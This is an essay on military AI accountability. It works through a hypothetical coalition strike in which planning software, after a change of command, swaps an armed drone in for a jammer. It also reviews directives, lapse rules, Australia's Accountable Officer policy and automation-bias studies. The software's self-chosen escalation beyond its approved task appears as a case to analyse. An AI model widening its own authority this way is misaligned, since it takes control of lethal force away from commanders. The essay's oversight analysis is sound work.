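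To deal with slow human review, Oktenli proposes holding a high-stakes action for a limited time and aborting it if authorisation does not arrive. This works well for the armed drone, which can usually fly home without firing. It works less well for air defence, where failing to fire at a real missile may kill the people the battery protects. For the cyber team, stopping after 09:16 is not enough, so the safe state for a power cut would have to include restoring the supply.

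People also need to know what will happen to them if they intervene. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp want states to build command pathways through which a person can override an autonomous weapon. They recall the Soviet officer whose computer warned of an incoming missile strike and rated the warning highly reliable. He declined to report it, and the warning was false. They would excuse an override that was justified in the circumstances, whatever its result, and hold the person responsible if it was unjustified.

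This is fair but incomplete, because officers will compare it with the penalty for doing nothing. If B risks punishment for wrongly recalling the drone but not for wrongly letting it continue, B has a reason to let it continue. The same test of what was justified should apply to both choices.

### Later designs and the lack of trials

The architecture behind Gillespie's proposal has run on real ground vehicles crossing rough terrain, where machine learning mainly helped them recognise obstacles. Those experiments show that the levels and nodes can control a vehicle, but they did not test whether authorised power keeps a team of people and weapons within its limits when the team changes. Gillespie applied the design on paper to a pilot receiving target recommendations, a care robot and the planetary rover.

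Industry has adopted a similar idea. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a team of drones that finds a target, chooses a drone for the strike and then stops because a person must make the next decision. A layer of fixed rules checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, geographical boundaries and human authorisations. The company gives no trial results, so its account is evidence only of what it intends to build.

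Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to compare different combinations of controls, and they list empirical validation among their open questions. In their fictional military exercise, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains, and an onboard chip blocks any manoeuvre outside its approved limits. Rescue is an easier test than targeting, where they leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

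Engineers may find it hard to prove that such limits hold. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites research showing that engineers can verify a robot's low-level controls, but that the supervisory software coordinating them remains largely unverified. Planning software like State Y's belongs to that supervisory layer. *Beyond Human Error*, from the CRUSER research programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that for human-machine teams, no current method connects the limits people want for a whole system to software requirements that engineers can formally verify.

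A trial could measure much of what matters without a formal proof. Researchers could transfer command during an exercise, remove a jammer four minutes later and record whether the machine's referral reached the new commander. They could repeat this with two, 20 and 100 referrals an hour to see at which rate commanders start to approve strikes they should stop, and to count the useful actions that the limits block.

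## Orders given in advance and written transfers between officers

A commander who receives a referral every 36 seconds cannot think carefully about any of them. One alternative is to decide before the operation what a machine may do once nobody has time to supervise it, and to put that in writing. A commander who gives such orders assumes that he or she will still be in charge when they apply and that the machines will be the same. If both change during an operation, officers also need to tell each other, preferably in writing, what they are handing over.

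### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls an order of this kind an advance control directive. Devitt (2023) proposes it for machines that people cannot follow in real time. Some act too fast, as in missile defence. Others are too slow to hold anyone's attention, such as an uncrewed vessel crossing a deep ocean at a few knots. Still others are too numerous for one person to watch.

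The model is the advance care directive used in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients who expect to lose the capacity to decide have used these directives to record which treatments they would refuse, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. A directive has more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with medical staff than if it followed a single conversation. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, arguing that a commander who signs after hearing only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision and so cannot be morally responsible for it.

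Preparing and using a directive would go roughly like this:

1. A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts gathers what the force knows about its own units, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather.
2. The team runs scenarios on a simulated battlefield. It slows down fast systems and speeds up slow ones, so that people can judge each decision at a human pace.
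3. The commander decides which actions the system may take, in what order and under what conditions.
4. The team sends these orders to the system in simulation and checks that it has received and interpreted them correctly.
5. The commander signs the directive.
6. During the operation, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and takes only the actions the commander has authorised.
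7. It records what it does and sends the record to the commander once they are back in contact. The team uses the record to improve the next directive.

The directive would describe the equipment and the conditions it suits, list the missions it covers, and set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and cover legal duties, safety, damaged machines and record-keeping. Devitt's list has no item on when a directive stops applying.

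Devitt argues that any justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, but does not argue for any particular weapon. The less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and software that responds to cyberattacks.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives, the medical model for such orders, have mostly failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations anticipate the choice that eventually arises. Devitt responds that forces can restrict machines to functions people can plan for, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement. This works for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but it is less reassuring for a system that regroups during an operation, because its situation, like a patient's, changes in ways the plan did not foresee.

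The analogy also fails on consent. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, but a commander's directive can endanger people who never agreed to it, such as the family in the building at 09:17. A military directive's authority therefore has to come from the law and the commander's position.

### Can limits set beforehand amount to control?

Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends "off-the-loop" weapon systems, which nobody can guide or override after launch. Wood argues that people can still control these systems, and that responsibility stays clear if people restrict how the system may operate and what it may target, and if each deployment results from a particular human decision.

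Wood's opponents hold a strict view of meaningful human control, the requirement that a person understands, supervises and can intervene in what a weapon system does. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when calling on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, but left it largely undefined. Some later definitions require supervision throughout an attack. Wood regards these as a disguised ban on fully autonomous weapons, since a weapon that always has a supervisor is never fully autonomous.

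Wood compares such weapons to a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which could make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. Wood holds that even if the owner could change the settings only early in the morning, the thermostat was still under the owner's control, and the owner simply forgot about the colleague. Similarly, a commander who sets a weapon's limits badly is responsible for the result, even if nobody could have intervened later.

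Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which a user offloads it. In the worked case, the difference depends on what State Y allowed its planning software to do. An officer who lets the software choose between jammers has decided to jam and delegated only the choice of equipment. Letting it choose any available unit also delegates the decision whether to jam or destroy, which is much closer to offloading.

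The thermostat has the same owner and does the same job all day. Suppose a new occupant takes over the office at 09:10 without learning the settings, and at 09:14 the thermostat switches from a fan to a furnace. The first owner may still be responsible for the settings, but the result hardly extends the new occupant's will. Wood's argument is therefore convincing when applied to whoever set the limits on State Y's software, but it does not show that Commander B controlled the strike.

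### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command, under which a commander sets intent and limits and is accountable for what machines do within them. They argue that close supervision depends on data links, which the enemy will try to jam, and removes the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. They would extend mission command to machines. Under mission command, NATO's official philosophy of command, a commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how.

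Hepworth and colleagues take the phrase from Devitt but use it differently. Devitt expects directives to be more detailed than orders to people, with many options and decision paths worked out beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine a mission, which it could divide into parts and delegate to other machines. Both approaches have risks. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. A machine free to delegate could turn a commander's single instruction into a combination the commander never considered.

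Their story of the wounded soldier and the uncrewed vehicle illustrates the freedom they have in mind. Before setting off, the vehicle proposes a fast but exposed route, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and gives concealment priority over speed, and the vehicle repeats the order back. On the way, dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the journey, before the fallen tree forces the 7% detour.

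The commander's order has two gaps. It does not settle whether the vehicle must wait for a reply after reporting a long detour, or what happens if the message fails. It is also unclear whether delays add up. If the detour comes on top of the earlier slowdown, the total is:

2–3% + 7% = 9–10%

That is about twice the 5% in the order, although the first delay was small enough to need no approval. In a directive for a weapon, either gap could be fatal. Silence should never count as permission to use force, and a directive should limit the total effect of small changes as well as the size of each.

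Letting a machine relax a limit to serve the commander's purpose creates a deeper problem. State Y's software could use the same reasoning to justify using an armed drone instead of a jammer, since either would silence a transmitter equally well. A commander's intent should therefore be able to narrow what a machine may do, but not widen it. Gillespie's authorised power already has this effect, because it forbids every action outside a node's limits.

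The evidence that machines can work under mission command is also thin. An earlier assessment by Robert Bunker gave mixed answers on whether machines can share understanding, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, with some qualifications, relying on the evacuation story. But they wrote the story themselves, including the vehicle's success, so it can illustrate their proposal but not confirm it. They do accept that mutual trust is impossible because a machine cannot trust its commander, even if the commander has confidence in it.

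Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing that Western armed forces apply mission command in considerably different ways, so coalition officers from State X and State Y could understand the same statement of intent differently.

### When a directive should lapse

Suppose Commander A had signed a directive covering the morning's tasks. After the handover to Commander B at 09:10, its prohibitions should remain in force until someone with the authority to lift them does so. A ban on strikes near the clinic, for example, protects the patients whoever is in command. A's permissions should lapse at the handover unless B has already read and adopted them, because they depend on a judgement that A made and B has not.

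Devitt's chapter partly supports this rule. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should understand the directive for every autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it, but leaves open whether the person who writes a directive should also command during the operation. If they are different people, the writer remains responsible for the directive's quality, while the commander is responsible for relying on it.

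Even a directive that B had adopted would not cover the 09:14 substitution, because the team would have tested scenarios with a jammer but no explosion. Other changes should also end part of a directive.

| Change | What should lapse | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| A new commander takes over | Permissions that the new commander has not adopted | At 09:10, unless B has adopted them |
| The kind of effect changes | Approval for that task | At 09:14, when the armed drone replaces the jammer |
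| The software changes or learns something new | Permissions that relied on tests of the earlier version | The timeline contains no update |
| Target information becomes too old | Permission to strike that target | Before 09:17, if nobody had checked the site recently |
| The purpose no longer exists | Approval for actions that served it | At 09:14, for the power cut, if it only supported the jamming |
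| Contact fails for longer than a set time | Permission to use force | Whenever the drone exceeds that time |

A change during an operation should end only the permissions it affects. If every change cancelled the whole directive, a force that regroups constantly would be unable to act. New commanders should adopt urgent defensive permissions before they take over, because an air defence battery that lost its permission to fire at each change of command might let a missile through.

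Lapse rules also work only if a person or system detects the change. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A change of commander is easier to detect than a false target because the force makes that change itself and can record it. The power cut is harder to detect because State Y's software would have to alert State X's cyber team that the jamming task no longer existed.

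### Australia's Accountable Officers

Australia has written rules for transferring accountability for military AI. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which became public in March 2026, requires an identifiable official to be accountable for what each AI-enabled function does. This Accountable Officer answers for the system at its current stage in the life cycle.

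Four rules apply when the Accountable Officer changes or delegates:

- Officials must document the transfer of accountability.
- The outgoing officer must first document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the next officer.
- This communication must cover the control model, which describes how people control the system and how it interacts with other machines.
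- An officer who delegates authority or responsibility must document that too, and remains just as accountable as before.

Earlier officials still answer for their own decisions and contributions, but accountability for the system's current state in effect passes to the new officer. The Australian Department of Defence uses both "transfer of accountability" and "transferring responsibility" for what seems to be the same event, which is unfortunate in a policy on accountability.

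Its example of a transfer is a system moving from acquisition into service, not a change of command during a mission. It suggests capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as Accountable Officers, all of whom look after equipment over long periods. An IEEE research group's 2024 framework similarly follows human decisions through the life cycle of military autonomous systems.

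If State Y had Australia's policy, the planning software would probably have the same Accountable Officer before and after 09:10. Even though the handover between A and B left the software out, investigators would still have a named person to ask why it could assign weapons. But that person might be in an office far from the operation and have no way of knowing that command had changed. Nobody would be the Accountable Officer for the combination of State X's surveillance and State Y's drones.

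The policy also does not cover the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, which has its own AI principles. So an operation like the worked case could involve two sets of rules even within one country.

### British and American rules

Britain's main equivalent is JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI. Under it, the major organisations within the Ministry of Defence appoint senior officers for responsible AI. Like Australia's Accountable Officers, they oversee systems on behalf of an organisation, which is a very different job from taking command of several drones for a morning.

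US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems concentrates on design. Systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also be easy for trained operators to understand, show their status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules would help B, who needs to know what the planning software is doing.

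The directive may not cover the software, however. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If the armed drone's crew fired the weapon themselves, State Y could argue that the software only assigned units to tasks.

The American rules may also be about to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Blycha and colleagues, writing in November, found no public evidence that the Pentagon had done so.

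The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 also makes individuals accountable, but for delivering results quickly. Each flagship project has a single leader who answers for whether soldiers get the software on time. This does not establish who answers for a strike once soldiers use the software.

### Orders that software can check

Blycha and colleagues would have software enforce Australia's paper rules. Their scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register each AI system with a signed electronic document naming its Accountable Officer and the limits of its authority. A transfer of accountability would take effect only when officers signed an amendment, which the system would add to a permanent log. An officer who delegated authority would issue a narrower electronic credential, but the log would still show the Accountable Officer at the top of the chain.

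The scheme treats a mission plan in the same way:

1. A planner writes an ordinary military order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that software can apply. Each rule specifies a condition, an act that it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give.
2. An officer approves the plan, and the log records that officer as the person who set its scope.
3. The system loads the rules it needs onto a chip in the drone before launch.
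4. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the rules, with or without a data link.
5. If the drone is out of contact, its authority ends when it reaches the limits in the plan, such as a time or an area.
6. When contact resumes, the drone returns its records and receives any order cancelling the mission.

AULA thus provides the lapse clause that Devitt's list lacks. It also addresses two of the changes in the table above. An unauthorised learning update can cancel a system's authority, and the software can refuse targeting data whose source it cannot verify. The record would then show which data each strike relied on, and this could settle whether State X's drone or State Y's maps supplied the wrong location.

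A chip without a data link can only apply the last version of the plan it received. If one of the strike drones was out of contact at 09:10, it would continue under the permissions A had approved, even though B was now in command. A short time limit would reduce this problem but would also bring drones home from missions they could lawfully have completed.

AULA would not replace a legal weapons review or the commander's own judgement of whether a strike is lawful. The log could record that B approved a strike and under which order, but not whether approving it was right. Blycha and colleagues warn that badly drafted instruments can do more harm than they prevent, and they leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

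### Who does what in a swarm

Naming one accountable officer can hide how many other people shape what a machine does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) includes a table of roles for people working with drone swarms. The report focuses on disaster response but comes from a Dutch project that also covers military use. Engineers must make the interface show how uncertain its information is. Operators watch the swarm and decide when to override it. The mission commander sets objectives and acceptable risks and authorises deployment, while the organisation provides procedures, training and evaluation. The table pairs each role with evidence, such as design tests, mission logs or debriefs.

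Longo presents this only as an example. It is useful because it includes the engineer who designed the alert as well as the commander who missed it. It would not be enough for the worked case, which has two commanders within minutes and organisations from two states. A list of roles must come with a record of who held each role and when.

Longo also recommends that screens show operators their current role, and that records include people's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. Investigators could then distinguish an officer who was overloaded from one who broke the rules or one who reasonably disagreed about what the rules required.

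### A transfer record for 09:10

The following record adapts the Australian rules to a change of command during an operation. It separates tasks, authority and accountability, because the 09:10 handover transferred only some of each. The limits on the software are the same as in the earlier example of authorised power.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Commander A to Commander B |
| Time | 09:10, or when B accepts if that is later |
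| Authority that passes | Tactical control of State Y's strike drones |
| Authority that does not pass | Control of State X's surveillance drone and cyber team, or of State Y's planning software |
| Tasks that pass | The strike drones' current tasks, each with its approved target and effect |
| Related tasks | Jamming, with no weapon approved; State X's power cut, due at 09:16 |
| Accountability that passes | For directing the strike drones after B accepts |
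| Accountability that does not pass | For A's earlier directions, which stays with A; for the software's settings, which stays with a named officer in State Y |
| What the software may change | It may replace a unit with one of the same kind. It must refer any added weapon to B, who needs a superior's approval |
| Alerts | All go to B's screen once B accepts |
| Known risks | Source and time of the last check on each target; civilian sites nearby; services that depend on the substation |
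| Permissions lapse if | The commander, software version or kind of effect changes, or a target check is more than 30 minutes old |
| If contact fails | The strike drones return without firing |
| Contacts | State Y's software officer; State X's cyber liaison officer |
| Acceptance | B repeats the limits back; A, B and the software officer sign; both headquarters receive copies |

The form would have to be ready before 09:10, with software filling in the routine entries. B could read it in a minute or two. If B had not accepted by 09:10, A would stay in command, because a late handover is safer than one that leaves nobody checking the tasks.

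With this record, B would have known that the jamming task did not include a weapon. An alert at 09:14 would have reached the right screen, and B could have compared it with an approved plan. B could then have used the three minutes to recall the drone instead of finding out what the original task had been. Someone reading the entry on the power cut could also have thought to look for the clinic, provided State X was willing to disclose which services would stop.

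The record would not have corrected a wrong location, and might have made one look more reliable by showing that somebody had checked it. Three signatures also cannot cover the whole operation, because State X's cyber team answers to its own superiors. Those superiors would need a similar record if command of the team changed.

An officer who signs a transfer may also be blamed more than they should be. Suppose State Y had let the software use any available unit and disclosed this in the form. B would have accepted the danger knowingly, but perhaps with no power to change the setting and only a minute to think about it. The signature should be treated as proof that B received the information, but not that B could act on it. Commanders also need a right to refuse a transfer, or to accept the drones on condition that State Y restricts the software first.

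### Learning systems, lost records and easier force

Some systems may be impossible to trace in the way these rules require. The Australian Department of Defence wants the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. If the planning software learns during the operation, the version that chooses the drone at 09:14 may differ from the one A described to B at 09:10. Devitt accepts that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

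A force could stop the software from learning during a mission, or save a copy after each change. Stopping the learning makes the record more dependable but gives up some of the software's ability to adapt to the enemy. Saved copies let engineers reproduce a decision later, although they may still not understand it. Officers can at least record who allowed the software to learn and within what limits, which would help identify an accountable person even if the cause of a particular choice remained unclear.

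Records can also disappear in combat. Under AULA, a drone that loses contact sends its records when the link returns, so it sends none if it crashes first. Headquarters may come under attack, and communications can fail, as they did at Kunduz. Copying the short transfer record to both states before the handover would preserve the starting position, but not what happened afterwards. Investigators should therefore not treat missing data as proof of an officer's innocence or guilt.

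Another objection is that better procedures could make force easier to use. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, argues that work on life cycles and responsible design concentrates on legal compliance and risks removing the ethical content from responsibility. For Schwarz, responsibility is a relationship with the people an action affects, who must be treated as human beings, not data points. On this view, two officers could complete a perfect transfer record without either of them thinking about the people their actions could harm.

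This is a fair criticism of what such a form can achieve, but not a good reason to do without one. The family's relatives would have even less chance of an explanation if nobody could establish who was in command. Schwarz's concern is more persuasive when applied to the number of strikes. If written approval makes commanders feel safe authorising attacks they would otherwise reject, a force could become more accountable for each strike and still kill more civilians.

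Wood explicitly assumes that the people who develop and deploy these weapons are trying to obey the law. A force that was not trying could complete every record without changing its conduct. Longo similarly warns that procedures may demonstrate control only on paper. Counting how often officers refuse a transfer or let a permission lapse would be one way to check. If officers refused none of several hundred transfers, even in exercises with deliberate errors in the forms, they would probably be signing without reading.

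## Training operators and commanders

An officer can read a transfer record, sign it in good faith and still not grasp what it means for the next seven minutes. To answer fairly for a system that changes during an operation, Commander B needs to be able to do four things:

- know what is connected now, such as whose drone is supplying the picture and whose software is assigning the tasks;
- know each part's limits, such as how precisely that drone can locate a building;
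- accept a handover or refuse it;
- notice when an earlier approval no longer fits, as happens at 09:14.

The record supplies some of the knowledge, but refusing and noticing are skills that B has to practise. Researchers have run few experiments with military personnel, so the size of training's effect on these skills is uncertain.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Most of the research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. B could make either error at 09:14, by approving a bad substitution or by assuming that nothing had changed because the screen showed no alert.

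*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most.

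Many participants had good reason to accept advice, however, because they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials where the advice was right in the total. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

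Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias "could be effective". The caution is warranted because nobody tested the cadets before and after their training. Other differences could also have contributed to the result. West Point selects its students, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the comparison group.

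Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. This figure may be misleading. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in about 44% of rounds:

236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519

The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

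The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Such errors are the more relevant kind for B, who may get no alert at 09:14.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems with a similar range of settings, from manual identification to automatic firing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services prepared their crews. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot, and critics found that Patriot training favoured rote drills over judgement. On the Navy's Aegis cruisers and destroyers, several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar contact, even when the system is in an automatic mode. In its 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe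 might be faulty.

On this account, the Army taught crews to trust the machine, which contributed to the 2003 shootings, while the Navy taught them to trust people. The Navy's approach failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. Distrusting a machine also does not necessarily make people cautious. Under the same 1991 manual, crews were to assume a contact was hostile if time was short and they could not get the correct friendly reply.

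A more recent Aegis case is closer to the 09:10 handover. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The cruiser ran air defence for the carrier's group, but according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had returned three days earlier and had not helped plan the previous day's air strikes. Its friend-or-foe equipment was failing, and the sailors on watch did not know this.

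Task & Purpose reported that the group had also had fewer chances than expected to train together before it deployed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little integrated training, weak cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a colleague's mistake. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the investigation also found that the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. So even in a service that favours human judgement, crews can rely too heavily on technology if they do not know which part of the system has stopped working. The Gettysburg and the carrier belonged to the same navy and had three days to get used to each other again, whereas B has seven minutes with drones from another unit, possibly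 from another country.

The Navy responded with 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis software, so any later improvement could be due to either. The older comparison between the Army and Navy has a similar weakness, because the two services differ in much more than training. It still supports the recommendation by Kahn and colleagues that operators should have to qualify on a system, and qualify again when it changes. Operators in a force that regroups hourly could not be tested after each change, so they would have to requalify on types of system combination instead.

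### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a much longer apprenticeship. A military dog's handler cannot see how the dog reaches its decisions, but knows from experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants people to learn opaque AI systems in the same way:

1. While engineers train the system, its future handlers work alongside them. They study its data and its mistakes, and try to trick or "break" it.
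2. During an operation, officers give orders to the handler, who judges whether the system can carry them out lawfully in the circumstances and halts a strike if it cannot.
3. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining.

Wood argues that this makes responsibility clear, because a handler answers for what the system does much as a dog's handler answers for taking off the muzzle. The analogy has limits, some of which Wood acknowledges. A fault in networked software can affect many machines at once, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Handlers may also become too attached to machines meant to be expendable. One bomb disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

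Familiarity can also make people less careful. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. McNeill had mostly seen the system work, whereas Wood's handlers would have spent weeks making theirs fail. This practice in causing failures may be the most valuable part of the proposal, but Wood only sketches it and reports no trial.

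The proposal is clearly hard to apply at 09:10, because B has never trained with State Y's systems and so is not their handler. Wood writes that nobody can simply buy a trained dog and expect it to obey, and a borrowed dog is no more likely to do so.

State Y could deal with this by lending the handlers along with the machines. Its drone crews already stay with the strike drones through the transfer, so B would command people who know the drones well and can refuse a strike. But the planning software makes the substitution at 09:14. If it has a handler, that person may be at State Y's headquarters and would need a direct line to B.

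Even then, the handler would know only how the software behaved in training. Nobody has trained with State X's surveillance drone, State Y's software and an armed drone doing a jammer's job. Joint exercises could cover the more likely combinations. For the rest, good handlers would at least recognise that the situation was unfamiliar. Wood says nobody can be sure how a system will behave in such situations, and that would be a reason to hold fire. Wood's idea therefore still applies to a borrowed system as a rule about who must come with it and when they should refuse to fire, but it does not make B responsible for everything the system does.

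### What commanders and planners need to learn

Handlers know one system well, while commanders have to judge situations in which several systems interact. Wood and Rebera argue that forces should train practical judgement, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, because no rulebook can list every relevant fact. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy fighter as a lawful target but fail to detect a good reason not to attack.

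They also treat judgement as a resource that can run out. If they are right, a commander who spends the morning on trivial referrals may have little left for an important one. Commanders would then need to practise leaving routine decisions to others, as well as making hard decisions themselves. Wood and Rebera think many of these human qualities cannot be quantified, which makes it hard for a force to tell whether the training works. The force can still count what officers do, such as how often they stop a strike they should stop.

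Planners need training at least as much as B does. A planner who lets the software use "any available unit" makes a decision whose results appear hours later on someone else's screen. Seeing their own rules applied in an exercise, with units they had not thought of, could teach planners more than a lecture on automation bias. It would also give them practice in foreseeing such results, which much of their own responsibility depends on.

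### Testing people and machines together

At a September 2024 summit session in Seoul, five specialists in defence research and testing set out how forces should evaluate teams of people and machines. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say the word "system" should include the people whose actions affect its performance. Many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but developers seldom check whether the person will do so. They also tend to ignore the possibility that the person will overrule the machine when it is right.

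Their example compares an AI system that is 95% reliable, but whose errors people struggle to correct, with one that is 90% reliable and works better with its operators. The less accurate machine can be part of the more reliable team. Suppose that each system assesses 1,000 targets and that people wrongly overturn 2% of its correct answers. In the first team people catch 20% of the machine's errors, and in the second they catch 70%:

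950 − 19 + 10 = 941 correct

900 − 18 + 70 = 952 correct

These catch rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. Developers can run software through huge numbers of test cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect a trial with people to get tens of participants at best. If 20 commanders all stopped a wrong strike, that would be encouraging but not conclusive. Even if commanders in general failed 14% of the time, a trial of 20 would still show no failures about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). No validated simulation of human behaviour can yet substitute for more participants.

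Helmer and colleagues also want forces to repeat the tests whenever the context of use changes, quickly and in the theatre of operations if necessary. Three minutes is too short to repeat them, so, as with legal reviews, a force would have to limit the software to combinations that people have already tested.

### When training makes the operator the one to blame

Once operator B has passed a course on the planning software, an inquiry can more easily conclude that B should have known better. B could then become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine that B could not really control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the blamed operator protects the technology and those who built or bought it.

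Devitt describes how armed forces create such operators. People often explain civilian deaths by pointing to "bad apples", who meant to do harm, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", conscientious people whose organisation put them in an impossible position. Others may blame them unfairly, or they may blame themselves more than their role justifies and suffer lasting psychological harm. Some may instead stop feeling responsible for anything the machine does.

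Devitt's main civilian example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across an Arizona road. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one and had made the safety settings less sensitive because the alerts distracted drivers. The car's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the driver to prevent the collision. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly at fault, but on Devitt's account was the only party the law held liable. Researchers have known since the Second World War, from studies of British naval radar operators, that people who monitor a reliable system gradually stop noticing problems. Uber therefore had good reason to expect a lone driver's attention to wander.

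Training less would not solve this. Instead, the people who decide how long B trains, who trains with B, where alerts go and how many people share the work should be accountable for those conditions. If the organisation failed to provide one of them, whoever was in charge of it should explain why and bear more of the consequences. A training certificate, like B's signature on a transfer record, does not show that B could have acted.

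The Gettysburg investigation put most of the blame on the captain, finding that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the ship's equipment and crew. But it also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor picture of the situation, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. By that reasoning, whoever kept the cruiser away from its group for 38 of 45 days also owes an explanation. The Navy has said it took "accountability actions" across all the operators involved, but TWZ reported that it withheld the names and any punishments, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone above the ship's level faced consequences.

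Officers could abuse the principle to avoid responsibility, since almost anyone in war can point to an unmet condition. A fair limit is that officers share the responsibility if they knew about the unmet condition, had a genuine chance to refuse the task and accepted it anyway. The chance is not genuine if refusing would end their careers.

### An exercise based on the worked case

Two allies could test all this in a simulation that runs from 09:10 to 09:40, with 60 officers taking turns as Commander B. Twenty would have trained for several weeks with State Y's software and crews. Another 20 would meet them for the first time at 09:10. The last 20 would also be new to them but would have a direct line to the software's handler, to test whether lending the handler makes up for B's inexperience.

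Each officer goes through several versions of the exercise in random order. In some, the software sends the armed drone to the wrong building, with or without an alert. In others, a superior has approved the drone and staff have just checked the site, so the right decision is to let it continue. Without the versions where the drone should continue, an officer could get a perfect score by stopping the drone every time.

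| Ability | What happens | What the staff measure |
|---|---|---|
| Know what is connected now | At 09:12 staff pause the simulation, hide the screens and ask who controls each unit | Share of correct answers |
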